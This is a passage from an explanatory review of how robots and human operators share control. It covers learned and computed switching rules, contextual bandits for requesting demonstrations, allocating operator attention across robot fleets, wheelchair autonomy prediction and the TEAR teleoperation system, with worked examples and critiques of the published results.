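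Transitions, the effects of actions on the state, are harder to learn than the drivers' behaviour. After 1,000 drives, the published formulas exclude nothing about a driver's behaviour in a given state until that driver has been in control there 39 times. They exclude nothing about an action's effects in a given state until the action has been taken there 688 times, because there are 1,875 possible next states and only three possible actions. Ten cars that pool their records collect those 688 observations about ten times as fast.

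UCRL2 can't share data in this way, because it learns a single set of probabilities that mixes the driver's habits with the road's response. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bounds for N teams are:

- UCRL2: N L |S| √( |D| T )
- UCRL2-MC with sharing: L |S| √( |A| T N ) + N L √( |A| |S| |D| T )

For one team in the driving simulation, the second expression is about 26% larger than the first, so separating driver from road does not improve the bound. The second expression is about 9% smaller than the first for two teams and 57% smaller for ten.

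Balazadeh and colleagues tested this with ten teams that had the same machine but different simulated humans, whose error had a standard deviation between 0 and 4. At a standard deviation of 4, a driver choosing between a clear road and one with a car in it would choose the car nearly 4% of the time. Over 5,000 drives per team, sharing gave clearly lower regret than UCRL2. Sharing also helped in RiverSwim, a standard six-state test problem, with up to 100 teams. In both tests, all the teams had the same environment. If some teams drove on snow and others on dry roads, pooled estimates would be wrong for both groups unless the state recorded the road surface.

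### Computing the switching rule instead of learning it

If the designer has a good model of the robot and both drivers, the robot may not need to explore. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) use their Flip-Team framework to compute the best switching rule in advance for one class of problems.

The robot's dynamics must be linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the driver's command. The costs must be quadratic, so doubling the distance from the target quadruples the cost. Each driver must also respond in proportion to the robot's deviation from the target. The expected future cost under either driver is then a quadratic function of the state. A computer can find the function's coefficients by working backwards from the last step, without a table of states.

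When the operator is in control, a handoff to the robot happens only if both agree. When the robot is in control, the operator can try to override it, which works with probability p, or both can agree to a handoff, which always works. Taking over costs the operator h, and requesting a handoff costs the robot a. Let G be the expected future cost under the robot minus the expected future cost under the operator. Compared with leaving the robot in control, the options change the expected cost as follows:

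| Option | Change in expected cost |
|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 |
| The operator overrides alone | h − pG |
| Both agree to a handoff | h + a − G |

An override is better than doing nothing when G is at least h/p. An agreed handoff is better than an override when G is greater than a/(1 − p). An override can therefore be the best option only if h/p is no greater than a/(1 − p), which requires:

p ≥ h / (h + a)

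With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the critical value of p is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the operator should override the robot when G is between 0.43 and 0.67, and the two should agree on a handoff when G is larger. If p is below 0.6, the operator is too unreliable for the team to depend on overrides, so the robot should ask.

The published rule is wrong in one range because it prescribes an agreed handoff whenever the conditions for the other two options fail. If p is 0.4 and G is 0.4, the rule prescribes a handoff, which raises the expected cost by 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 compared with doing nothing. The proof, in the companion paper *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), compares an agreed handoff with an override but not with doing nothing. Requiring G to exceed h + a for an agreed handoff would correct the rule.

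### What the override probability means

The two papers interpret p differently. In the companion paper, it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which may be below 1 because of a slow interface. In the other, it is the operator's propensity to intervene, which may depend on trust or workload. Both papers use the same formulas, but these suit the first meaning better. It makes sense to charge h when an attempt fails, because the operator has still made the effort, but an operator who never tries has made none. If the charge applied only when the operator intervened, the expected change would be p(h − G), and the threshold for an override would be h, regardless of p.

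Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p from how often the operator intervenes when the robot is in control and has not asked for a handoff. A running version updates the estimate at each step:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the operator intervened, otherwise 0)

With λ = 0.9, an estimate of 0.6 rises to 0.64 after an intervention and falls to 0.54 without one. A low estimate may mean that the operator is inattentive, in which case Banik and Hovakimyan suggest an alert. But an attentive operator would also leave a robot alone if it were flying well, and counting interventions doesn't distinguish the two cases.

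### The altitude test

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated quadrotor that moves only up and down. It starts above its target altitude and has 30 steps of 0.1 seconds to descend. Both drivers are standard feedback controllers. The one representing the human corrects errors quickly at a high cost, and the autonomous one is slower and cheaper. The switching rule knows p in advance: 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last eight. The results are averages over 1,000 random starting states:

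| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human when the error exceeds 1.0 | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's total cost is 6% lower than the human's and 11% lower than the autonomous controller's. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% over the human and 47% over the autonomous controller, which do not match these totals. Flip-Team should have some advantage, because it minimises the same cost that the test measures and has the correct model. The error-based rule did worse than either driver alone, but Banik and Hovakimyan report only one setting for it, and a different threshold might have done better.

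The behaviour Banik and Hovakimyan describe also doesn't fit the theory. They say that when the robot is in control, the human keeps trying to override it through the early and middle phases while the robot makes no request. But in the first nine steps p is 0.3, half the critical value, so an override alone should never be the best choice during them.

In the companion paper, Banik and Hovakimyan simulated a car keeping to its lane and compared upper limits on cost across all starting states of a given size. Flip-Team's limit was 219.8 when the autonomous controller started, compared with 222.5 for the human alone, 230.2 for switching at fixed intervals and 270.2 for the autonomous controller alone. Letting the human drive throughout therefore achieved nearly all of Flip-Team's improvement over full autonomy. The test also provides little evidence about overrides, because p was 0.6 and the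 critical value for its costs is 0.67.

### What the designer still has to supply

UCRL2-MC needs a list of states and actions and the three kinds of cost, and learns the rest by letting both drivers drive. Flip-Team avoids that exploration, but the designer must supply the robot's dynamics, a model of how each driver responds, the length of the task, the running costs under each driver, the values of h and a, and either p or enough recorded interventions to estimate it. Banik and Hovakimyan's earlier *Flip Co-op* (2025) extends the framework to a person and a robot whose goals partly differ, and requires a description of both sets of goals. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) covers unknown linear dynamics and bounds the regret of learning them while the system switches between modes.

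Modeling a person's responses as linear is a strong assumption. An operator who ignores small errors and reacts sharply to large ones does not respond in proportion to the error, so the computed future costs would be wrong even if the model of the robot were perfect.

The designer's choice of takeover costs also matters. In the altitude test, reducing h from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the critical value of p from 0.6 to 0.33. An operator who intervenes 40% of the time would then count as reliable enough for the team to depend on, even though the operator's behavior had not changed.

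## Learning to ration a person's time across attempts and robots

Balazadeh and colleagues' algorithm could switch drivers at every step. For a short job, it is often simpler to decide once, before the attempt starts, whether the robot or the operator should do it. When several robots share an operator, someone also has to decide which robot gets the operator's attention.

### Contextual bandits

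In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees the situation (the context), chooses one option and observes the reward. The choice has no influence on the next situation, so an option's Q-value is just its expected immediate reward. The doorway calculation in the first section was a decision of this kind. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler facing a row of them has to find out which pays best.

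The difficulty is that the learner never sees what the other options would have paid. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, had this problem with Yahoo's front page. A visitor who ignores one article gives no sign of whether they would have clicked on another. Their algorithm, LinUCB, gives each option a a score and picks the highest:

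score(a) = θₐᵀx + α √( xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x )

x is a list of numbers describing the situation, and θₐ is a list of weights fitted to the rewards from option a so far. Their product is the estimated reward. The square root measures the uncertainty in that estimate. Each trial of option a adds to the matrix Aₐ, so the uncertainty shrinks as the option is tried more in situations like x. The number α sets how much the uncertainty counts.

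Suppose a robot has two controllers for one kind of doorway, and x is always 1. After n trials, the estimate is the number of successes divided by n + 1, and the uncertainty is 1/√(n + 1).

| Controller | Trials | Successes | Estimate | Uncertainty | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 24 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| New | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

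With α at 0.5, LinUCB tries the new controller first, because three trials are too few to judge it. If the new controller fails, its score drops to 0.62 and LinUCB picks the old one for the next doorway. With α at 0.2, LinUCB picks the old controller from the start. Balazadeh and colleagues' planner used the same optimism when it tried drivers on which it had little data. LinUCB has since become a standard baseline, and Jiang and colleagues compared their exploring robot's policy with it.

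### Pricing demonstrations and failures

*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023; first published in 2020) uses a contextual bandit to assign each attempt at a task to the operator, a controller that learns as it goes or, in some tests, a ready-made controller. It counts human effort as 1 for a demonstration, in which the operator does the task by teleoperation, and 5 for a failure, to reflect the time a person needs to recover the robot.

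For each option, the bandit calculates an optimistic cost:

5 × (1 − p − ασ), plus 1 if the operator drives

Here p is the estimated chance of success and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. In the experiments, the operator was assumed to always succeed, so the operator's cost is 1. The robot therefore makes the attempt when p + ασ is at least 0.8. For example, if p is 0.6 and σ is 0.25, an α of 1 gives a total of 0.85, so the robot makes the attempt. An α of 0.5 gives 0.725, so the robot leaves the job to the operator.

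The system estimates p by counting past successes and failures, giving more weight to those from similar situations. Before any evidence, p is 0.8 and σ is 0.35, so the robot starts by trying. One failure in an identical situation cuts p to at most 0.19, and the operator takes over in that situation. But the system uses only the last 50 attempts to judge the learning controller. Once the failure is older than that, the estimate drifts back to its starting value and the robot tries again. This partly solves the problem of Basich and colleagues' delivery robot, which stopped learning about doors it always left to the operator.

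The learning controller uses reinforcement learning on every attempt, whoever was in control, and also learns to copy the successful demonstrations. Copying alone would limit it to the operator's habits, so the training skips any demonstrated action that, by the robot's own value estimates, is clearly worse than what the robot would have done.

Rigter and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that pushed a block across a table and a simulated wheeled robot that drove through a gap of varying width. They averaged the total costs over 15 runs. The last row of the table follows from the assigned costs, since using an operator who always succeeds adds a cost of 1 per attempt.

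| Method | Block pushing (1,200 attempts) | Driving through a gap (400 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, α = 0.5 | 790 | 358 |
| Bandit, α = 1 | 820 | 366 |
| Bandit, α = 2 | 758 | 438 |
| Demonstrations first, then the learner (best setting) | 934 | 349 |
| Ready-made controller only | 1,613 | 443 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4,947 | 1,811 |
| Operator every time | 1,200 | 400 |

In block pushing, the bandit's best setting used 220 demonstrations and had about 108 failures, for a total cost 37% lower than that of an operator doing everything. Driving through the gap was easier to learn, and the bandit had little advantage there. Collecting 130 demonstrations and then letting the robot drive had a slightly lower total cost than the bandit, but a designer would not know in advance that 130 was a good number. With only 70 demonstrations, the same approach had a total cost of 517.

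They also ran the bandit once on a real Turtlebot, which had to get through a partly closed door 400 times. The bandit used 142 demonstrations and had a total cost of 442, which works out to 60 failures. A run that collected the same number of demonstrations at the start had a total cost of 517, or 75 failures. Under the same cost settings, however, an operator who drove every time would have had a total cost of only 400, so the bandit would have needed more attempts to make up for the cost of learning.

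The bandit compares only the costs of the current attempt and does not account for how a demonstration would improve the robot's later attempts. The demonstrations were still useful because the bandit requested them where the robot was weak. With a strict limit of 120 demonstrations in block pushing, the bandit's robot reached a high success rate sooner than one that received all 120 at the start.

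The penalties also matter a lot. In block pushing, the bandit used 281 demonstrations when the penalty for a failure was 3, and 421 when it was 7. The penalty for a demonstration was always 1, even if the operator had just given ten in a row.

### Predicting how much a question burdens someone

In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed penalty for asking the person with a learned one. Their robot arm picks up food with a fork for people who can't feed themselves. The context comes from a photograph of the food. The robot can choose among six ways of angling the fork or ask the person which to use. The operator is the person eating, who gives advice but doesn't drive the arm.

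To measure the workload a robot's questions create, they ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Participants answered a question every minute or two, sometimes while adding numbers or transcribing a video. Some questions were multiple choice, some asked for a box around a piece of food, and some were open-ended, such as why the robot had failed to pick up a piece of melon. After each question, participants rated how demanding, rushed and effortful it had been. The combined workload score averaged 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of nearly 0.3).

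A linear model then predicts the workload from the person's initial workload and the recent questions. For most participants in the later feeding study, "recent" meant the last 50 seconds. Questions in the training data came at least a minute apart, so that window would usually have contained only one. Models with longer windows predicted no better. The data therefore give little support to the idea that questions wear people down over a meal.

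The rule for asking, LinUCB-QG, compares the two fork angles with the highest estimated success. It subtracts a pessimistic estimate for the best angle from an optimistic estimate for the second-best. The robot asks for help when this gap is larger than the predicted workload times a scaling factor. Suppose the best angle has an estimated success rate of 0.7, give or take 0.2, and the second-best 0.6, give or take 0.25. The gap is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. With a scaling factor of 1, the robot asks for help at a predicted workload of 0.3 and acts alone at 0.4.

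This rule can make the robot ask pointless questions. If two angles both succeed 90% of the time, give or take 10%, the gap is 0.2, and the robot may ask even though either angle would do.

In simulation, Banerjee and colleagues tested the rule on banana and carrot, which the robot had not trained on. Its behaviour depended heavily on whose workload ratings the model had learned from:

| Workload model trained on | Foods the robot asked about | Average chance of success per attempt |
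|---|---|---|
| People without limitations | 87% | 0.67 |
| Everyone | 67% | 0.50 |
| People with limitations and therapists | 33% | 0.34 |

Always asking gave 0.73 and never asking gave 0.29. The robot became more considerate towards people with mobility limitations, the users it is meant to help, but many more of their bites failed. On a combined score for success and workload, the rule did slightly worse with the third model than either always asking or never asking, though the differences were well within the variation across three runs.

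The feeding study went better. Nineteen people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, tried the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. LinUCB-QG had 26% higher success than LinUCB without questions. It increased workload 47% less than always asking did, though always asking gave slightly higher success. LinUCB-QG mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork, and handled the other two foods alone.

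The participant with multiple sclerosis reported low workload with every method, possibly because they are used to asking for help in daily life. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person, but a model based on group averages would have predicted the opposite. Participants had no second task, so the study didn't test questions that interrupt a conversation or a television programme.

### Learning which robot the operator would choose

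When one person supervises many robots, their attention becomes the limit before their skill does. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained a model on how people supervised four robots, few enough to watch properly, and then used it to choose which robot the person should control when there were twelve.

The model assumes that the operator has a private score φ(s) for how useful it would be to take over a robot in state s. The chance that they choose robot i is:

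P(i) = e^φ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^φ(sⱼ)

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator picks them with probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. A small neural network learns φ by maximizing the probability of the operator's recorded choices. Each robot's score depends only on its own state, so a network trained with four robots can score twelve without retraining. The software then switches the operator to the robot with the highest score.

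This method uses supervised learning and treats each handoff as a comparison between robots. A classifier trained on states where the operator did or did not take over would label a robot in serious trouble as fine whenever another robot was in worse trouble. In simulations where the correct choice was known, the comparison model picked the right robot out of twelve 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the classifier.

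Because the method treats handoffs as comparisons, adding 5 to every robot's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The scores can therefore rank robots but can't show whether any of them needs help. The method suits an operator whose whole job is to drive one robot after another, but not someone with other work who needs to know when to come back to the screen.

Twelve people, with an average age of 21, tried the method in a video-game maze with hazards and health packs. Each first trained the robots by demonstration, then managed four robots, and finally managed twelve, with and without the model choosing which robot to control. Teams earned significantly more reward with the model. Participants found guiding the robots easier with it, rating it 4.5 out of 7 compared with 2.9 without it. They also felt more successful with the model at first, but after seeing their scores they rated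 their success about the same in both conditions. In a pilot version, the software only highlighted the suggested robot. People found this confusing and preferred the automatic switch.

The models differed between people. One participant's robots couldn't finish the maze, and that model sent the participant to robots near the goal. Another participant's robots had trouble around health packs. These differences are encouraging, but Swamy and colleagues compared the model only with people choosing robots unaided. A simple rule, such as switching to the robot that had gone longest without progress, might have helped as well. Their hardware test was a demonstration in which one of the researchers controlled up to three small robots.

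### Why a ranking is not enough

Later work on larger fleets also gave each robot its own priority. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) computed the priorities from a known model of how robots fail and recover, and got close to optimal results in simulation. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied fleets that learn from the help they receive. They measured return on human effort, which is roughly the fleet's total reward divided by the time people spent helping, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people.

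Their priority rule sends people first to robots that have stopped and need a reset, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, then to robots at risk of failing. Early in training it leaves the stopped robots idle, because a person's time is better spent teaching than resetting a robot that will soon fall over again. With 100 simulated robots and 10 simulated supervisors, the return was up to 8.8 times that of the baselines. With four real arms and two real people, the advantage was small. One reason Hoque and colleagues suggest, which also applies to the feeding robot, is that a robot may be uncertain simply because several actions are equally good. In their model, people also move between robots instantly and understand each new situation perfectly.

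Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study software agents that share one person and can do other work while they wait for an answer. They prove that no ranking of the agents is always optimal if it sets each agent's priority from that agent's state alone.

A small example shows why. Each request takes the operator one minute. Robot B is stuck, and each minute of delay adds a penalty of 2. Robot A also needs help to finish, but it has two minutes of other work it can do in the meantime, and each minute of delay after that adds a penalty of 5. The operator should help B first, since A can wait a minute without losing anything. Now add robot C, identical to A. If the operator still starts with B, either A or C finishes a minute late, for a penalty of 5. If the operator helps A and C first, B waits two extra minutes, for a penalty of 4. So A should now come before B, although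 neither A nor B has changed.

Wang and colleagues propose a policy that also estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Over 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The policy requires the probability that an agent will find the answer alone and the probability that the person is available. A simple ranking is still optimal when every agent is stuck, has nothing else to do and can get the answer only from the person. The operator should then start with the agent whose delay has the highest cost. Several rescue robots wedged in rubble would be close to this case, provided each takes about as long to free.

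### Fleets in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems have moved from simulated supervisors to people working with real robots. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve robot arms doing laboratory jobs such as moving test tubes. One walked among the robots, reset them and called for takeovers, while the other wore a virtual-reality headset and drove whichever robot needed help. A neural network also learned to call for takeovers, with the moments when the first person called for one as positive examples and normal operation as negative examples.

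After one or two rounds of training on the robots' own attempts and the human corrections, the arms succeeded 80% to 95% of the time. Zhai and colleagues compared ways of selecting the training data, so these figures don't show how well the takeover network predicted when a human should take over. The network's labels may also have the flaw that hurt Swamy and colleagues' classifier, if the person on the floor didn't call for help because the driver was already busy.

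*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) gives some evidence that robots that learn when to call for help can do so less often as they improve. This earlier system retrained its failure predictors after each round of use. The predictors raised fewer alarms over time, while robots and people together kept succeeding more than 95% of the time.

When more than one person can help, the system also has to choose whom to ask. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) studied a nursing robot with one helper in the room and one at a distance. The software learns each person's abilities from how quickly they resolve failures, then assigns new failures based on those abilities, the urgency of the problem and how much work each person has already done. In a study of twenty people working in pairs, the share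 of failures resolved in time rose from 69% with random assignment to 85% with the software. Random assignment is an easy baseline to beat here, because some objects were too big for the robot to grasp and only the person in the room could move them. A rule that sent those failures to that person would have closed some of the gap without any learning.

As robots improve, one person can cover more of them. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the operator's workload from tests with a single robot. In the most demanding of four tasks, the operator stepped in for 42 seconds out of 1,365, so ten such robots would occupy one person about 31% of the time. In the easiest task, the figure was 8.5%. These averages don't show how long robots wait for help. If the robots in the most demanding task needed help at independent moments, roughly one call in four would come while the operator was busy with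 another robot, so an allocation policy still matters even when the operator is idle most of the day.

The largest change is that the operator may no longer be better at the task than the robot. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robots shared what they learned across fleets of up to 96 machines. On all five tasks, including folding clothes and packing phones, the resulting policies succeeded more often than people teleoperating the same robots, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Rigter and colleagues' assumption that the operator always succeeds would be badly wrong here. When the operator succeeds less often than the robot, handing over a whole attempt lowers the chance of success, even if the operator's time is free. Calling a person partway through an attempt that is going wrong could still be worthwhile, but success rates for whole attempts don't measure how often people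 can rescue a failing one.

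## Neural networks that switch control of wheelchairs and remote arms

A robot that calls a person partway through an attempt must decide when to call. Chiou and colleagues tried to copy people's timing with a single threshold. A neural network can use many more signals, but researchers must first find out which are informative. Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues (2021) did this for a powered wheelchair in *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation*.

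### Recording shifts on a wheelchair

The operator of a wheelchair sits in it, so there is no communication link to fail. The chair had a joystick, a laser range finder and three levels of autonomy:

- **Teleoperation.** The chair does what the joystick commands.
- **Autonomous stopping.** The chair blocks commands that would cause a collision.
- **Blended autonomy.** The joystick and an obstacle-avoidance planner count equally.

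Sixteen people without motor impairments, aged 21 to 37, drove the wheelchair through obstacle courses that included a doorway, a ramp, a tight turn and a moving obstacle. They also had to watch gauges on a tablet and respond to malfunctions, which kept them busy enough to want help at times.

Drivers could ask aloud for more or less assistance, and the experimenter then changed the level. A safety rule also raised the level by one step when an obstacle had been within 0.65 metres for more than 3 seconds, and lowered it when the nearest obstacle had been more than 0.75 metres away for more than 3 seconds. If a request conflicted with the rule, the request took priority. Requests and the rule together produced 1,044 shifts between levels, or about 11 per trial.

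Each moment of driving then got one of three labels: shift up, shift down or no shift. "No shift" was correct 99.5% of the time, so a model could have reached 99.5% accuracy by never predicting a shift. Miller and colleagues therefore discarded most of the "no shift" examples from the training data. They also scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

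### Which signals predicted a shift

Classical machine-learning models used five hand-designed measures. Two described how smoothly the driver moved the joystick and how often the driver gave commands. Another two compared the driver with the obstacle-avoidance planner, measuring the difference between their commands at that instant and the distance between the paths those commands would produce. The fifth was the distance to the nearest obstacle.

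There were five classical methods, including random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. Six deep networks received the raw signals instead and had to find their own measures. The best results were:

| Signals | Classical model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 59.2% | 59.5% |
| Driver compared with planner | 85.4% | 58.6% |
| Both, plus obstacle distances | 91.9% | 86.0% |

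Guessing would score 45.9%, so the driver's joystick input alone predicts a shift slightly better than chance, and disagreement between the driver and the planner predicts it much better.

The joystick result fits an older observation in *Semi-Autonomous Mobility verses Semi-Mobile Autonomy* (Miller, 1999, a different Miller). When an earlier robotic wheelchair stalled in narrow doorways, as it tended to, drivers pushed the joystick forward harder and harder. When the chair stopped because it seemed boxed in, they moved the joystick almost at random, looking for any direction that worked. The plan was for the chair to recognise these patterns, temporarily give the driver's commands priority over obstacle avoidance, and then switch back by itself. Switching back mattered because the chair's only known high-speed collisions had happened after drivers turned obstacle avoidance off and forgot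 to turn it on again.

The deep network in the middle row scored surprisingly poorly, given that it received both the driver's and the planner's commands and only needed to compare them. It probably had too few examples. The 60% of the data used for training contained around 630 shifts, spread over three levels of autonomy that each needed a separate model. The classical models didn't have to learn the comparison from the data because they used hand-designed measures.

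The 91.9% is harder to interpret because the safety rule made some of the shifts and depended only on obstacle distance. A model that receives the distance can partly reconstruct the rule without learning anything about people. Miller and colleagues suggest this as one reason the deep networks improved so much when given the laser data. The same problem may affect the comparison with the planner, since the planner steers away from obstacles and its commands will differ most from the driver's when an obstacle is close. Miller and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,044 shifts came from drivers. Training and testing on the drivers' requests alone would have given a clearer answer.

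Even a balanced accuracy of 91.9% would be too low for a switch that acts on every prediction. Suppose the model is right 91.9% of the time on each label. In 1,000 moments with 5 shifts, it would catch 4 or 5 of them and raise about 81 false alarms. Only about one in twenty predicted shifts would be real. A working system needs to filter out most of the false alarms before it switches control.

### From student drivers to wheelchair users

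A policy trained on these records would also face a distribution shift when used by someone who needs a powered wheelchair. Some users steer by sipping and puffing on a tube, which gives a few fixed commands, so measures of joystick smoothness would mean something quite different for them.

More recent work from the same laboratory does not learn when to switch. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues built on a commercial system that slows the chair near obstacles and drop-offs. When that system would slow the chair a lot, their software checks 21 directions close to the one the driver chose and picks the one that best balances safety and the driver's intention. Otherwise it lets the driver's command through. The driver can turn the redirection off with a button.

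Three wheelchair users completed all the planned sessions. For a man who steered by sip and puff, safety incidents fell from 16 without assistance to 9 with slowing alone and 3 with redirection added. For a man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision, they fell from 33 to 4 with slowing alone but only to 7 with redirection, perhaps because unexpected turns disoriented him. The third, a skilled driver, had 2 or 3 incidents in every condition. Three people are too few to show how common each pattern is. Still, a switching policy trained on pooled records would have given the first two men the same level of help in the same situation, although they had the fewest incidents with different levels.

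### A remote arm with two ways to fail

When the operator is far away, a bad link stops commands from reaching the robot, which is another reason to switch control. In *TEAR*, Zhang, Liu and Li (2026) studied a small robot arm that either follows a remote operator or runs on its own controller. The arm's controller doesn't need the link, but it may stall or misjudge the scene. The switching system, also called TEAR, runs on the robot, so it can still switch control when the link is down.

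The controller is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. TEAR leaves it unchanged and decides only whether its commands or the operator's reach the arm. For that decision it uses:

- **the state of the link:** latency (how long commands take to arrive), jitter (how much that delay varies) and packet loss (the share of commands that never arrive);
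- **four cues from the camera:** progress towards the goal, stalling, engagement between the gripper and its target, and anomaly, meaning a known kind of undesired state;
- **the arm's joint positions, and who is in control now.**

Three of the camera cues come from CLIP, an existing model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Each cue has a pair of opposite descriptions. For progress these might be "the orange is on the plate" and "the orange is on the table". If m₊ and m₋ are the scaled scores for how well the image matches each one, the cue is:

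cue = e^m₊ / (e^m₊ + e^m₋)

With scores of 20.5 and 20, the cue is 0.62. The stalling cue needs no text because it depends on how many recent images are almost identical to the one before. An arm that has stopped moving may be stuck or may have finished, so the progress cue is needed to distinguish the two.

The cues differ only slightly between successful and failed attempts. In ten recorded attempts with oranges, average progress was 0.53 in the six successes and 0.49 in the four failures, and average engagement was 0.98 and 0.97. Stalling differed most, at 0 in the successes and 0.13 in the failures. Each task also needs its own descriptions, written and selected with the help of labelled demonstrations.

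### Predicting a handoff just before it happens

TEAR learns from an expert who switched between teleoperation and the arm's own controller. Zhang and colleagues label an update as positive if the expert switches at any of the next ten updates. If the expert switches at update 100, for example, updates 90 to 99 are all positive. Labelling only the instant of each switch would give very few positive examples, and the network could learn nothing about what leads up to a switch.

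The model is a temporal convolutional network. It slides small filters along the recent history of its inputs, and each layer combines readings further apart in time than the previous layer does. The filters are causal, so they use only past and present readings. The model outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a handoff is in the near future.

In the published test, the network received the last 16 updates, which span about a quarter of a second because the simulated system updates 60 times a second. The camera cues change only every two-thirds of a second, so most 16-update windows contain the same camera readings repeated. Smoothing the cues beforehand and including the stalling cue both add some older information, but the network itself can hardly track how progress develops.

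The system uses the same score to switch control in both directions. A predicted handoff moves control from the operator to the arm's controller, or from the controller to the operator, depending on which is in charge. The network predicts when to switch but doesn't compare the operator with the controller, so a false alarm during a total loss of the link, while the controller is in charge, would give the arm to an operator whose commands can't reach it.

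### Two thresholds and a cooldown

A gate turns the scores into handoffs. It starts armed. When the score reaches 0.40, the gate switches control, disarms itself and starts a cooldown of 20 updates. It rearms once the score drops below 0.30, even during the cooldown, but it can't switch again until the cooldown ends.

Suppose the arm's own controller has control and the network produces the scores below. At updates not in the table, the score is between 0.30 and 0.40.

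| Update | Score | What the gate does | In control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Nothing, because the score is below 0.40 | Controller |
| 2 | 0.43 | Switches, disarms and starts the cooldown | Operator |
| 3 | 0.46 | Nothing, because it is disarmed | Operator |
| 5 | 0.42 | Nothing, because the score has not yet been below 0.30 | Operator |
| 8 | 0.27 | Arms itself again | Operator |
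| 12 | 0.44 | Nothing, because the cooldown lasts until update 22 | Operator |
| 23 | 0.41 | Switches, disarms and starts a new cooldown | Controller |

This gate switches twice, whereas one that switched every time the score reached 0.40 would have switched five times. The cooldown prevents flickering, but it lasts only a third of a second in simulation and two-thirds of a second on the real arm, so an operator could still lose control again almost as soon as they got it.

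Using a lower threshold to reset a switch than to trigger it is called hysteresis. Household thermostats work similarly, and Baxter's autonomy levels had the same kind of gap between thresholds. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used hysteresis in a way that does more for the operator. The robot calls a supervisor when a network predicts that the robot's next action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount. While the supervisor is in control, the software can measure that difference directly, and it returns control only when the difference is well below the amount that triggered the call. The robot therefore has to meet a higher standard to regain control than to keep it. TEAR's lower threshold sets no such standard, because TEAR's score measures only whether a handoff is coming.

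Hoque and colleagues also worked out why fewer, longer takeovers are better. Each takeover involves two changes of control. If each change takes a person as long as L robot actions, ten takeovers of two actions each take 20L + 20, and two takeovers of ten actions each take 4L + 20. When L is 5, the totals are 120 and 40, though the person controls the robot for 20 actions in both cases. On three simulated tasks, their method made 60% fewer switches on average than an earlier one that used a single threshold, and the robots performed as well as those of the best existing methods.

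### Ten attempts per method

Zhang and colleagues tested TEAR on a simulated arm that moved oranges onto a plate and a real one that did the same with yellow ducks. Software degraded the link on a schedule that changed every eight seconds, from almost perfect to a level at which no commands got through. Each method had ten attempts in each setting:

| Who was in control | Successes, simulated | Successes, real | Seconds per success, simulated | Seconds per success, real |
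|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 9 | 10 | 15.3 | 28.3 |
| Arm's own controller only | 6 | 5 | 33.4 | 59.5 |
| TEAR | 9 | 9 | 45.2 | 63.7 |

With TEAR, the operator was in control for 19.8% of the steps in simulation and 27.4% on the real arm. TEAR probably outperforms the arm's own controller, but ten attempts are too few to establish this in either setting alone. Across both settings, TEAR succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and the arm's own controller in 11 of 20, a gap that would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

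TEAR saves less operator time than the percentages suggest, because attempts with it take much longer. The operator drives for about a fifth of a 45-second attempt, or 9 seconds, compared with 15 seconds when the operator does the whole job. On the real arm, the operator drives for about 17 seconds instead of 28. Both are reductions of roughly 40%, but the operator has to stay available for two or three times as long. Part of the delay may be a selection effect, because TEAR's successes probably include difficult attempts that the arm's controller would have failed, and failed attempts don't count in the controller's average.

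The operator alone was faster than TEAR and at least as successful, despite the bad link. When commands stop arriving, the arm holds its position, and the operator can carry on afterwards because the oranges and ducks haven't moved. TEAR could help more in a task where something moves or spills during the pause.

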